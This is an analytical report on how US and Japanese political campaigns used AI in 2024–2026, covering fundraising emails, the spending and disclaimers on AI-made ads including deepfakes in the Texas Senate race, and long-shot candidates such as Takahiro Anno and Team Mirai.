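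Much campaign AI use produces nothing a detector could find. The data, from federal races and four states, include 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. For 48 percent of them, the detectors found no AI content (a second figure in the same paper implies 46 percent). The most common purchases were Prompt.io, Calltime AI, Grammarly and Otter AI, ahead of OpenAI, and most of these tools help with outreach or logistics. Only four candidates had paid for software that makes images, audio or video.

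Payment records also miss most users. *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (Slashdot, 2026) cites a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for an OpenAI subscription in the 2026 cycle. That count excludes candidates who use free accounts or whose consultants pay for the software.

The analysis excludes about 45 percent of the candidates because the researchers found nothing to score. In 2024 they found a website for 97 percent of US House candidates but only 61 percent of state house candidates. The funding result covers only campaigns with a website, and the poorest campaigns are probably the most likely to lack one. It also leaves out candidates for mayor, governor and attorney general, for whom the researchers had no funding data, and candidates outside the two main parties.

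The wider study excludes outside groups, paid television and all video. It also omits nearly everyone who lost a primary, and an unknown candidate challenging a well-funded favourite in a primary is the sort of candidate cheap AI might help. The researchers did not measure quality, reach or votes, so a post that 40 people saw counts as much as one that four million saw.

### Hours saved on fundraising emails

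Tech for Campaigns, a nonprofit that does digital work for Democrats in state races, has measured how much labour AI saves. In July 2023 it sent two versions of an email for 16 campaigns, one that staff wrote alone and one that they wrote with Google's Bard chatbot. That autumn it repeated the comparison with 25 emails for four candidates for the Virginia House, using ChatGPT. According to Axios' *AI turbocharges campaign fundraising* (2024), the Bard emails raised 3.5 times as much per hour of work as the staff-only versions, and the ChatGPT emails raised 4.4 times as much. A person reviewed and edited every AI draft.

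The figures of 3.5 and 4.4 times measure money raised per hour of work, not total money raised. If both versions of an email raise the same sum, a figure of 3.5 means the work took 71 percent less time, and 4.4 means 77 percent less. The saving in regular use may be smaller. *Democratic Campaigns Expand Use of AI Tools for Outreach and Fundraising*, an unsigned summary of the group's later work, puts the average cut in drafting time at 34 percent with the group's own AI tool, which would raise the money per hour by only about half. Tech for Campaigns wants Democrats to adopt AI, so it isn't a neutral judge.

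Businesses get savings of a similar size. In a trial at the wine retailer Wine Access, which Chicago Booth describes, researchers estimated that AI drafts with a human editor would cut the cost of writing marketing emails by 75 to 83 percent. The company spent $375,000 a year on its three writers. A city council campaign has no such payroll to cut, so any savings come as free time.

The time AI saves matters more when staff is scarce. In an invented example, a candidate and one volunteer have 20 hours a week between them and spend ten of those hours writing. If AI cuts the writing time by 70 percent, it frees seven hours and raises the time left for voters from ten hours to 17. A large campaign has 800 staff hours a week and spends 120 of them writing. The same cut frees 84 hours, but raises the time left for everything else only from 680 hours to 764, or 12 percent. As in the earlier example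 with money, the ratio between the two campaigns' remaining hours falls, from 68:1 to 45:1, while the gap grows, from 670 hours to 747.

The value of the time AI saves also depends on whose time it is. In a Senate campaign, AI saves a junior writer's time, while in a very small campaign it saves the time of the candidate, who would otherwise have to choose between writing an email and meeting voters. Digiday reports that a candidate for mayor of Bowling Green, Kentucky, who had one volunteer, used an AI tool called Quiller to write fundraising emails faster. Small campaigns are often short of help. In a Pipeline Fund survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, which Campaigns & Elections cites, 49 percent said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed.

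The value of the extra hours to a small campaign depends on how it uses them. Writing more fundraising emails favours the campaign with the longer mailing list, because one extra email to 500,000 people raises more than one to 500, whereas knocking on doors doesn't depend on a list. ABC 17 News' *AI experimentation is high risk, high reward for low-profile political campaigns* quotes a state house candidate named Cook, who filled a website with AI-generated articles, pictures and podcasts and put the time into canvassing. "My wife and I did 4,500 doors down here," Cook said. The canvassing may not have won votes, since Kalla and Broockman found that such contact wins none on average in general elections, although Cook was probably less well known than most of the candidates they studied.

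### Skill and the size of the team

AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2026) reports a survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants. In March 2026, 57 percent used AI daily for work, up from 34 percent a year earlier. Thirteen percent named the cost of the tools as a problem, making it the least common complaint.

But larger firms use more advanced versions. The survey asked about enterprise or custom-built tools, and about agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

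| Share of consulting firms | 1–5 employees | 6–25 employees | 26 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for enterprise or custom AI tools | 14% | 33% | 61% |
| Use only free AI tools | 18% | 4% | 2% |
| Have used AI agents | 33% | 37% | 49% |
| Expect to use AI significantly more in the 2026 midterms than in 2024 | 44% | 49% | 72% |

Each group has only about 60 to 80 people, so the difference in agent use between the smallest and largest firms could be chance, but the difference in enterprise tools is too big for that. These are consulting firms, not campaigns, and a three-person firm may well have a senator as a client. But a campaign that hires a large firm gets the use of better tools than the free ones that a campaign without consultants has to work out by itself.

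Learning to use AI tools is an obstacle. AAPC's *Artificial Intelligence in Political Consulting* (2025), the previous year's survey, found that consultants who avoided AI did so largely because they did not know how to use it or felt uncomfortable with it. This is presumably even more true of first-time school board candidates. The University of Texas team also warned that small campaigns often lack the money and know-how to get the most from AI.

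The best direct evidence on skill comes from an August 2024 experiment by Higher Ground Labs, which funds campaign technology for Democrats. It asked professional agencies to make short video and image ads about abortion with four increasing levels of AI use, then tested 15 of the ads on 37,867 adults in 11 battleground states. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content* (2024) reports that AI could save time and money without making the ads less persuasive, "but not always". The teams with more AI expertise were the ones that saved resources and still matched the best human-made ads. All the teams worked for established agencies, so the experiment doesn't show how amateurs would have done. The tools have also changed a lot in two years, and some of what took expertise in 2024 may no longer require it.

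New uses of AI, though, keep raising how much organisation a campaign needs. Anchor Change, a newsletter on technology and elections, describes a system in which a canvasser records a voice memo after a visit, and an AI agent transcribes it, notes the issues the voter raised, drafts a follow-up text and loads it into the campaign's texting software. This would save a lot of work for a campaign that has canvassers, a voter file, a texting contract and somebody who can connect them, but it would do little for a candidate who has none of these. In the newsletter's May 2026 survey of 68 campaign professionals, reported in *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, 63 percent used AI every day, but only 29 percent used custom or in-house tools, and nearly all the users of those tools were executives or directors.

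Jackson and Harper (2025) call AI a "force multiplier" for campaigns in *Promise and Peril*, a study based on 20 interviews from late 2024. The Republican senators' campaign committee made much the same point to NOTUS, saying that a campaign still needs "smart, talented operatives" and that AI increases what each of them can do. By this reasoning, AI adds most to campaigns that already have many skilled staff.

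Investment in specialised campaign technology seems to matter less than skill. Republican-aligned funders have put far less into such technology than Democratic ones. One of them, Startup Caucus, had announced a single investment of $50,000 since 2022, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025). Yet 64 percent of Republican consultants in the 2026 AAPC survey used AI daily, against 49 percent of Democrats, and Republican candidates scored slightly higher in the study by Gueorguieva and colleagues. General-purpose chatbots are good enough for most drafting, so a party or candidate can do without special campaign software.

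Small campaigns can also hire people with the skill, if the price falls enough. Phil Vangelakos of the Republican firm Push Digital Group told Campaigns & Elections that one employee can now use AI to make, in a few hours, a production for which a traditional television producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000. A quarter of the candidates in the funding analysis each raised less in their whole campaigns than a single advertisement would have cost at the old price. The firm now accepts clients it used to turn away, including state house candidates.

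## AI-generated advertisements in the 2026 midterm elections

Gueorguieva and colleagues left out video, paid television and outside groups, which together account for most of the money in a large race. The Wesleyan Media Project covered some of these in 2026 by listing political ads made at least partly with AI. Its researchers had found less than $50,000 of spending on such ads in the whole 2024 campaign. By 11 October 2026, they had found 220 ads with more than $137 million in total spending, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

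### How the researchers counted the ads

The Wesleyan Media Project published three counts before the election. The May count appeared in its *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) and the September count in its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Greenwood (2026) detailed the October count in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*.

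| Wesleyan's counts in 2026 | 28 May | 4 September | 15 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ads found | 33 | 164 | 220 |
| Spending on them | $19.7 million | just under $80 million | over $137 million |
| Share of ads from Republican or conservative sponsors | 70% | 80% | 81% |
| Share of ads from Democratic or liberal sponsors | 18% | 11% | 12% |
| Share of ads with an AI disclaimer | 48% | 31% | 27% |

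To find the ads, the researchers followed news reports, searched for ads with disclaimers saying they used AI, and looked for AI-made images in the ads they were already tracking. They also looked for deepfakes, in which a real person appears to say or do something they never did. By September, staff were passing likely AI ads to the team, which confirmed each one before adding it to the list.

The count is a minimum because no federal rule requires sponsors to disclose AI, and many uses are hard to detect. Michael Franz, a co-director of the project, said his team catches obvious deepfakes, such as a Maine ad in which Barack Obama pats a Republican candidate for governor on the back, but misses subtler uses. The team could easily miss an AI-made handshake that replaces stock footage, for example.

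Part of the increase from 33 ads to 164 came from the staff finding ads they had missed, because in May they had only just begun checking ads for AI. But 20 of the 33 ads on the May list had first run since the start of April, so sponsors were also making more of them.

A higher figure appeared after the election. In *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, Deck (2026) credits it to Loreben Tuquero of Poynter, a journalism institute, and doesn't mention Wesleyan. Deck says the sum is more than 3,000 times the 2024 level, which implies a 2024 figure of about $62,000 or less. That fits Wesleyan's "less than $50,000", so the $187 million is probably a later total from the same count, though this is a guess from the arithmetic.

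The item also attributes 90 percent of the ads to Republican-affiliated groups, which is unlikely given that their share was 81 percent in October. Reaching 90 percent would have required about 200 new Republican ads in the last three weeks and none from anyone else. The 90 percent is more likely a share of spending, which was already 88 percent Republican in October.

### The AI share of political advertising

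Most of the $137 million went to showing the ads, not making them. The total comes from AdImpact's spending estimates for each ad, which average about $620,000. Phil Vangelakos of Push Digital estimates that a traditional producer would charge $20,000 or $30,000 for one production. At that price, filming all 220 ads would have cost $4.4 million to $6.6 million, or 3 to 5 percent of the total. AI can't have saved these sponsors much more than that, unless they would otherwise have filmed something far more expensive.

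AI ads were a small part of political advertising. In May, the $19.7 million was about 1 percent of the just under $2 billion that advertisers had spent on congressional and governor's races. Wesleyan Media Project's *In House, Dems focus more on cost of living* (2026) counted almost $3 billion by 9 August. Spending kept rising in the four weeks before the September count of AI ads, so their share in September was at most 2.7 percent. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put the total above $7 billion by late October, so the $137 million was about 2 percent. If the researchers missed two of every three dollars spent on AI ads, the October share would still be about 6 percent.

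AdImpact has raised its projection for the whole cycle from $10.8 billion to $11.6 billion, according to TV Technology's *Study*. The $187 million is 1.6 percent of the new projection.

A press article, *Political Candidates Spending An Obscene Amount of Money on AI-Generated Election Slop* (Wilkins, 2026), gave a much larger figure, nearly a quarter of all midterm ad spending. Wilkins divided the $137 million by a Wesleyan total of $565 million. But that total covered only House and Senate races up to 1 March 2026 (Wesleyan Media Project, *Groups account for over 60 percent of spending*, 2026), while the AI count runs to October and includes governor's races. In the two weeks to 11 October, advertisers in the Ohio and Texas Senate races alone spent $196 million, more than the project had found was spent on AI ads in the entire cycle.

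### Who paid for the ads

Republican-affiliated sponsors accounted for 88 percent of the $120 million in October spending reported in Tech Times UK's *Voters Could See a Flood of AI Political Ads in US Midterms* (2026). Independents and nonpartisan issue groups bought the few ads that party-affiliated sponsors did not.

The Republicans' financial advantage was too small to explain their 88 percent share of spending on AI ads. In April, their national committees and allied super PACs held roughly double the cash of their Democratic counterparts, according to OPB's *4 charts show where money is going in the midterms* (2026). Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026) puts advertising in Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October at $267 million for Republicans and $196 million for Democrats. The Republican side therefore accounted for 58 percent of Senate ad spending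 in that period.

Attitudes to AI probably explain more of it. Travis Ridout, another co-director, told Fortune that campaigns adopt new technology slowly because they worry about how their own voters will react. He thinks Republican voters are more open to AI ads because leaders such as Donald Trump have backed building AI infrastructure. Axios reported in *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) that many Democratic operatives worried about privacy risks and losing their jobs, and that the party had mostly kept AI out of its ads.

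Democrats clearly have the tools, since their candidates scored almost the same as Republicans in Gueorguieva and colleagues' study of text and images. The parties seem to differ mainly in their willingness to show voters conspicuous AI video. Wesleyan's method probably exaggerates even that difference, because a fake video of an opponent is much easier to spot than AI-made background footage. A party that used AI only for backgrounds would hardly appear in Wesleyan's count.

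Democrats lost little by avoiding AI in large races. A Senate campaign that films all its ads instead of generating them with AI gives up perhaps 3 to 5 percent of its advertising, but a state house candidate who does the same may have no ad at all.

The party split doesn't show how much of the money came from candidates and how much from outside groups. Outside groups probably paid for most of it, since they dominate advertising in the expensive races. In the two weeks to 11 October, they accounted for 82 percent of ad spending in the Ohio Senate race and 77 percent in Texas. One PAC, Make Oklahoma Great Again, spent over $200,000 on airtime for an ad in which Mike Mazzei, a Republican candidate for governor, embraces an AI-made Hillary Clinton. Republican sponsors aimed some of their AI ads, including this one, at other Republicans, so not all of the $120 million went towards beating Democrats.

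Relying on outside groups made Republican airtime more expensive. In the two weeks to 11 October, the Republican side spent 36 percent more than the Democratic side on Senate ads but ran only 20 percent more spots on broadcast television (146,000 to 122,000). If both sides spent the same share of their money on broadcast, Republicans paid about 14 percent more per spot. That premium is several times what AI could have saved them on production.

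### The Texas Senate race

In January, during the Republican Senate primary, the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, shared a video made partly with AI that showed the incumbent, John Cornyn, dancing with the Democratic congresswoman Jasmine Crockett (Texas Tribune, 2026). Paxton defeated Cornyn in a run-off on 26 May and then faced the Democrat James Talarico.

Some of the most widely seen AI ads of the year depicted Talarico. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit, in which Talarico appears to wear a dress and sing about transgender children to the tune of "My Favorite Things". It had drawn millions of views by late June. An ad from Paxton's campaign showed an AI-made Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented speech on God and gender. Talarico replied in a short video,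 calling deepfakes misleading and pointing to past attempts to ban them by law.

While the Citizens for Sanity ad was spreading, Paxton's side was far behind in paid advertising. Fortune (2026) reported that Talarico and allied groups had spent nearly $30 million on ads between the run-off and early September, compared with less than $3 million by pro-Paxton groups. Then MAGA Inc., a fund associated with Trump, put in $10 million. The figures in the October rows below are Wesleyan's totals multiplied by its party shares, with everything that wasn't pro-Democratic counted as pro-Paxton.

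| Texas Senate ad spending | Talarico's side | Paxton's side | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-off to early September, before MAGA Inc. | nearly $30 million | under $3 million | Talarico, about 10:1 |
| 28 September to 11 October | $26 million | $70 million | Paxton, 2.7:1 |
| 12 to 25 October | $30 million | $60 million | Paxton, 2:1 |

An ad with millions of views was useful to the side that was behind in June, but it was worth less than the number of views suggests. Facebook and Instagram ads in the 2024 European Parliament election cost roughly €4.60 per thousand views, so five million views would cost about €23,000. American prices are probably higher, but many of the people who saw the Talarico song must have lived outside Texas.

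Outside money then reversed Talarico's spending lead. According to the Wesleyan Media Project (2026), advertisers spent over $112 million on the race between 8 and 27 September, and outside groups accounted for 82.5 percent of it. Paxton's campaign spent almost nothing on ads beyond about $800,000 that it coordinated with the Republican Party. In the following two weeks, Talarico's campaign spent $16.6 million and Paxton's spent $0.7 million. Talarico outspent Paxton by about 25 to 1, but with the groups included, Paxton's side led by 2.7 to 1. Paxton was in one sense a badly funded candidate who used cheap AI video, but his allies could pay for as much airtime as he needed.

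Campaign filings may list a payment without naming the ad, so it is hard to tell what an AI ad cost to make. The closest example comes from Michigan, where The Front Line Action attacked the Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed in a video that disclosed its use of AI. EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Political Ads Draw More Than $137 Million Ahead of U.S. Midterms* (2026) cites a September filing that lists $80,000 for media and $12,187.50 for production, both spent against El-Sayed. If those payments were for the AI video, production made up 13 percent of the total.

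In Texas, any plausible saving on production is tiny compared with spending on airtime. Suppose Paxton's allies made ten AI ads and saved $30,000 on each. At the $200 per vote that Sides and colleagues estimated for Senate advertising, the $300,000 saved would win 1,500 votes. Over the four weeks to 25 October, Paxton's side outspent Talarico's by about $74 million, which would win 371,000 votes at the same rate. That figure is certainly too high, because each extra ad wins fewer votes at such volumes, but even a tenth of it would be about 25 times the gain from the AI savings.

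The argument that AI mattered in Texas therefore can't be based on cost savings. Paxton's campaign could not have filmed Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon at any price. If an invented scene is more persuasive than ordinary attack footage, its advantage grows with the number of people who see it. In October, the side with more airtime was also the side making these ads.

### Disclaimers and voters' reactions

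Thirty states require some kind of disclaimer on political ads that use AI, according to Greenwood. There is no federal requirement. The Federal Election Commission declined to write new rules in 2024, saying that the existing law against fraudulent misrepresentation already covers AI, and the Federal Communications Commission proposed disclosure rules for some radio and television ads. *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2026) attributes the large number of ads that don't disclose AI to the patchwork of state laws.

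Laws requiring disclaimers on political ads that use AI may not produce many disclaimers. Wisconsin had such a law by the 2024 election, when Steve Lavin told PBS Wisconsin that he had not seen or heard any ad use the disclaimer. He thought sponsors were either hiding their use of AI or avoiding it because of the penalties.

The share of identified AI ads with a disclaimer fell from 48 percent in May to 27 percent in October, probably because of how the researchers found ads rather than because sponsors became less honest. In May, searching for disclaimers was one of their main methods. As staff got better at spotting AI by eye, they added more ads without disclaimers.

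In September, 69 percent of the ads had no disclaimer, but they accounted for 78 percent of the spending. Sponsors spent an average of about $550,000 on each ad without a disclaimer and $350,000 on each ad with one. They may fear that a disclaimer weakens an ad, or the most expensive races may have been in states that don't require one. To measure how a disclaimer changes an ad's effect, researchers would have to show randomly chosen voters the same ad with and without it. The spending figures can't replace this experiment, because sponsors choose which ads to label and how much to spend on each.

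In a September 2026 poll of 1,568 likely voters by the foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants, 95 percent called it unacceptable to make an AI video of an opponent saying something they never said, and 84 percent objected even to candidates using AI copies of their own voices in their own ads. Sixty-six percent were very concerned that deepfakes could change how other people vote, but only 33 percent were very concerned about their own vote. People who disapprove of an ad can still absorb its message, and Ridout warned that voters may be influenced by a video they recognise as fake.

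The Higher Ground Labs experiment suggested that an AI ad's persuasiveness also depends on its makers' skill. According to EconoTimes, a report by New York University's Center on Technology Policy concludes that nobody has established whether obviously artificial political content changes election results. The report suggests that such content may be more useful for mobilising supporters and raising money than for persuading people.

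Small campaigns can tolerate much more backlash against AI ads than large ones can. With the hypothetical budgets used earlier, and assuming that votes rise in proportion to spending, the small campaign would break even with an AI ad 28 percent less persuasive than a filmed one. The large campaign would lose votes if its AI ad were more than about 4.5 percent less persuasive. Making an AI ad purely to save money is therefore a bad risk for a Senate campaign unless it is confident that voters won't mind.

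### What the November results can show

Democrats made gains in November, even though Republican sponsors had paid for nearly nine-tenths of the AI advertising. The result doesn't show that the ads failed, because Republicans had other reasons to do badly. Fowler had described a public that was worried about the cost of living and gave the president low approval ratings. House Democrats also gained 41 seats in the 2018 midterms, during Trump's first term and well before campaigns could make such ads.

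AI was also a campaign issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and governor's races in which Democrats ran ads on AI or the power of technology companies, with about $60 million behind the ads by some estimates. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to keep campaigning on the subject, so it has a reason to present the message as a success. Still, 70 percent of Americans, including 63 percent of Republicans, oppose data centres being built in their area, according to a Gallup poll that Rogelberg cites. Election results do not separate voters who turned against a Republican because of a data centre from those who did so because of a deepfake.

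Any backlash against the ads themselves would have been too small to see. At $200 a vote, the $120 million behind Republican AI ads would have won at most 600,000 votes. If using AI made those ads 10 percent less effective, Republicans would have lost at most 60,000 votes, an average of fewer than 1,800 in each of the 34 states where AI ads ran. If AI made the ads 10 percent more effective, they would have gained the same number. Neither change would stand out in a Senate race, though either could decide a very close one.

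Comparing races with and without AI ads would also be misleading, because sponsors chose where to run them. If they saved the most aggressive AI ads for races they feared losing, those races would tend to go badly even if the ads helped. Green and Krasno faced the same problem in measuring the effect of incumbents' spending. The Texas result can't show whether AI ads worked either, since voters there saw them among roughly $300 million of advertising between 8 September and 25 October. Comparing neighbouring counties in different television markets, as Sides and colleagues did, would get closer to an answer, but researchers would still have to separate the effect of AI from the effect of running more ads.

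## Little-known candidates who relied on AI

Ken Paxton had rich allies, so saving on production hardly mattered to him. The saving should matter most to little-known candidates with little money and no such allies. Mark Meckler, who runs the political group Convention of States Action, argues in Davis Vanguard's *AI Could Empower Insurgent Candidates in 2026 Elections* that a candidate who uses AI well can make a commercial in a few hours that matches one from a rival with $50 million. He says AI can then place the ad on social media, track the response and adjust the placements, so the candidate no longer needs a consultant who charges about 15 percent for placing ads. He predicted "a wave of candidates without big funding winning primaries" in 2026.

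Primary voters can't rely on party labels to choose between candidates, and Sides and colleagues think advertising works mainly by introducing voters to candidates they don't know. A chatbot lets a candidate with no staff answer thousands of questions, which used to require a large phone bank.

The article's argument about commissions is weaker, because a poor campaign that stops paying consultants 15 percent gains on a rich rival only if the rival keeps its consultants. The article's only election results are for 20 primary candidates with funding linked to AI interests. Only one of them lost, but they had extra money, so their results don't show whether AI helps candidates with less.

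### Takahiro Anno's run for governor of Tokyo

Takahiro Anno, a software engineer and science fiction writer, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 at the age of 33. According to *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), he had no party, no campaign organisation and no money for advertising. An AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions from voters during a continuous 17-day livestream. Anno also posted the manifesto on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code, and accepted 87 changes from the public.

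Anno came fifth of 56 candidates with 154,638 votes, or 2.3 percent. The incumbent, Yuriko Koike, won with 2.9 million, about 19 times as many. Anno lost his deposit of 3 million yen, about $19,000, because he got less than a tenth of the vote.

This was a remarkable result for an unknown candidate, but the avatar's conversations can explain little of it directly. Even if every question had come from a different Tokyo voter who then voted for Anno, those voters would have cast under 6 percent of his votes. The rest came from people who watched without asking anything, heard about the campaign elsewhere or liked the manifesto.

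Shinji Ishimaru, another independent and a former mayor of a small city, came second in the same election with 1.66 million votes, more than ten times Anno's total. He built his campaign on social media. By one analysis, YouTube videos about him drew over 100 million views in total, as did videos about Koike and about the third-placed candidate, Renhō. This huge unpaid audience seems to have helped Ishimaru much more than an avatar helped Anno.

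Anno's votes probably didn't come from television coverage of the avatar either. In *日記2024-07-10* (2024), a collection of online notes, a voter who backed Anno complains that the mass media ignored the campaign until the votes were in and then asked for interviews. Anno made a similar complaint on television, noting that the avatar could answer questions, unlike "AI Yuriko", the incumbent's own AI double. These complaints come from Anno and a supporter, and Schneier on Security's *Japan’s Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* credits Anno's AI and distinctive views on technology with winning attention. Both accounts could be true if the attention came mostly online.

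Anno had technical skills that a typical poor candidate lacks. He founded a chatbot company in 2016 and later co-founded another firm that sold AI services to large businesses. Volunteer engineers also joined his campaign. At least in 2024, a candidate without those skills would have had to pay for them.

### Team Mirai in national elections

Anno founded a party, Team Mirai ("Team Future"), in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house of Japan's parliament that July. In February 2026 the party won 11 seats in the lower house, exceeding its target of five. Its party list received 3.81 million votes. Asia Times reports 3.97 million, which seems to include the party's votes in single-member districts. The party would have won two more seats, but it ran out of eligible candidates on one regional list after dropping its top candidate there over past work for a company involved in an accounting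 fraud.

This report has no comparable figures for the parties' campaign spending, but their annual state subsidies give some idea of their resources. The amounts below come from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *令和７年分政党交付金の変更決定等* (2025) and its 2026 decision, *令和８年分政党交付金の交付決定*. The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) is the dominant governing party.

| | 2025 upper house | 2026 lower house |
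|---|---|---|
| Team Mirai's party-list votes | 1,517,890 (2.6%) | 3,813,749 (6.7%) |
| Seats won | 1 | 11 |
| Team Mirai's subsidy for the year | ¥48 million | ¥568 million |
| LDP's subsidy for the year | ¥13.16 billion | ¥15.36 billion |
| Ratio | 273:1 | 27:1 |
| Gap | ¥13.11 billion | ¥14.80 billion |

The ratio fell by nine-tenths while the gap grew by about 1.7 billion yen. In both years the ministry set Team Mirai's subsidy after the election, so the subsidy was a result of its votes. The party had no subsidy when it won its first seat. It still needed some money, because a new party must field at least ten candidates to run a national list and pay a deposit of at least 3 million yen for each.

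Team Mirai's 2025 entry in the official election bulletin, which local authorities deliver to households at public expense, listed a phone number where voters could put questions to an "AI Anno." Before the 2026 election, the party's policy app collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions. Anno told Schneier and Sanders that the team relied heavily on Claude Code, an AI programming tool, to build its software.

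One of the party's apps, Action Board, gives supporters points for putting up posters, handing out flyers or reposting the party's messages. Supporters recorded about 100,000 actions a day shortly before the 2026 vote. AI's most useful contribution may be that it helped a small team build software that organised volunteers to reach voters, though the same app would not help a campaign with no supporters.

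Team Mirai's policies probably won it more votes than its software did. Chai and Crabtree (2026) point out in *The Untold Story of Japan's Election* that it was the only party to reject cuts to the consumption tax outright, a position any party could have taken without a chatbot. This made Team Mirai the obvious choice for voters worried about the national debt, while the other parties split the votes of people who wanted a cut.

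AI may also have helped as part of the party's image. Chai and Crabtree suggest that the party's talk of AI and data drew young and unaffiliated voters. A party that campaigns on technology gains credibility from building good technology, but the same tools would do much less for a candidate running on crime or hospital closures.

Larger parties are already starting to adopt the tools. Anno's team published its work to make running easier for future candidates, and Team Mirai releases its code for anyone to use. The Democratic Party for the People, whose 2026 subsidy was nearly five times Team Mirai's, launched its own Action Board. The LDP has agreed to use Team Mirai's app for explaining bills and its tool for tracking political money.

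### American firsts and the value of novelty

Jason Palmer, a little-known businessman, beat President Joe Biden in American Samoa's Democratic caucuses in March 2024. Palmer campaigned remotely, using AI avatars. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* lists his win among examples of long-shot candidates who found AI useful and got press coverage for using it.

Palmer beat Biden by 51 votes to 40. He had lent his campaign more than $500,000, a small budget only in comparison with Biden's. Biden had little reason to spend anything on 91 voters. Six voters switching sides would have reversed the result, and Palmer won none of the other primaries. The case shows that a remote campaign can win a tiny contest that its rival neglects, which was probably true before AI as well.

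In December 2023, Shamaine Daniels, a Democrat running for Congress in Pennsylvania, became the first candidate to use a conversational AI phone caller. The caller, named Ashley, phoned thousands of voters. It told them that it was an AI, spoke in a deliberately robotic voice and could answer questions about Daniels's policies. Daniels had been the party's nominee in 2022 but lost the 2024 primary to Janelle Stelson, a former television news anchor who was already familiar to many voters.

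Ashley, an AI caller, would be harder to use now. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices under the law on robocalls, so campaigns generally need a person's consent before using such a voice to call their mobile phone. A campaign with a long list of supporters who have agreed to calls can use an AI caller widely, while a newcomer has to build the list first.

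In October 2024, two long-shot challengers to Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, debated an AI stand-in for him after he declined to attend. The stand-in drew news coverage that an empty chair would not have. Beyer easily won reelection.

Ashley's calls reached thousands of voters who answered the phone, and the news stories reached many more people, most of them outside the district. A campaign can repeat the calls but can't expect the same coverage, because the novelty of an AI caller attracts reporters only once. AI ads are no longer news either, after the 2026 midterms. Schneier on Security also expects voters who have seen years of deepfaked memes from the White House's own account to be desensitised to AI in politics.

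Campaigns can still get coverage by being outrageous, but rivals can outdo them. In the 2024 Tokyo race, candidates outnumbered the 48 spaces on the official poster boards. One small party entered 24 candidates and rented out poster space to anyone who paid. "We have to be wacky or we don't get media attention," its leader said in The Independent's *Election campaigning tests Tokyo’s patience with nudity and AI characters*. AI makes stunts cheaper for everybody, but news coverage is limited.

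### Spencer Pratt's fans and Andrew Cuomo's ads

Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, ran for mayor of Los Angeles in 2026. People widely shared AI videos that put him and the other candidates into scenes inspired by comic books. Fans made many of the videos (FiftyPlusOne, 2026), and Pratt reposted them. This gave the campaign free production and distribution, so it is close to an ideal example of AI narrowing spending advantages.

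Pratt was unusual, though, because he had been on television years before entering politics, and fans make videos for people they already care about. An unknown school board candidate has the same software but no fans to use it. As with earlier social media, unpaid reach went to someone who could already hold an audience.

Many of the viewers could not vote for Pratt, because only people registered in Los Angeles can vote for its mayor. FiftyPlusOne speculates that such videos spread mostly among online influencers who already like the candidate. The videos can still bring followers, donations and a national profile. Donations are the best way to turn national attention into local votes, because a candidate can spend them on reaching residents. Petrova and colleagues found that Twitter also brought donations to political newcomers, although the sums were small.

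Andrew Cuomo, the former governor of New York, was famous and well funded in the 2025 race for mayor of New York City. A super PAC supporting him spent more than $20 million on the Democratic primary, which he lost to Zohran Mamdani, a state legislator little known at the start of the race. Cuomo then ran as an independent and used AI to make ads that autumn. One showed an AI-generated Cuomo doing various jobs around the city. Another, which the campaign posted and quickly deleted, showed criminals endorsing Mamdani. The ads drew widespread criticism, and Cuomo lost in November by about nine points.

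The AI ads came after the primary, so they can't have caused the defeat there, and nobody has isolated their effect on the general election. Mamdani's popular videos mostly showed him talking to New Yorkers on the street. They were cheap to make without AI, and AI-generated versions would have lost what people liked about them. Mamdani, a little-known candidate, overcame a spending disadvantage through unpaid reach and a large volunteer operation, while the better-funded side used AI.

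Voters' distrust of AI could reduce the benefit that unknown candidates get from cheaper video production. The foundation of the American Association of Political Consultants added AI disclaimers to a mix of real and fake videos. FiftyPlusOne reports that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted them less and were less receptive to their messages. Because some of the labelled videos were real, the experiment measured the effect of the label, not of AI footage. A label that lowers trust may be especially harmful to a candidate whom voters are meeting for the first time. Pratt's videos carried no labels, and California law requires them only where a video is meant to harm a candidate or deceive voters.

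### Candidates who used AI and lost

Reporters and researchers pick out the campaigns that did well. *Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025), a survey of AI's political uses, describes Anno's avatar as perhaps the most effective use of a candidate chatbot. The survey chose it from many attempts after the results were known. Suppose 1,000 long-shot candidates use AI, and 1 percent of long shots win without it. About ten of the 1,000 would win even if AI had no effect, and each win would look like evidence that AI works.

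Some little-known candidates who relied on AI lost badly. In the British general election of July 2024, Steve Endacott stood in Brighton as "AI Steve", promising that a chatbot would collect residents' views and shape how he voted in Parliament. He came last, with 179 votes. That summer, Victor Miller ran for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and promised to let a chatbot called VIC make the decisions. He got 327 of about 11,000 votes. Both men drew international news coverage, but the novelty did not win them many votes.

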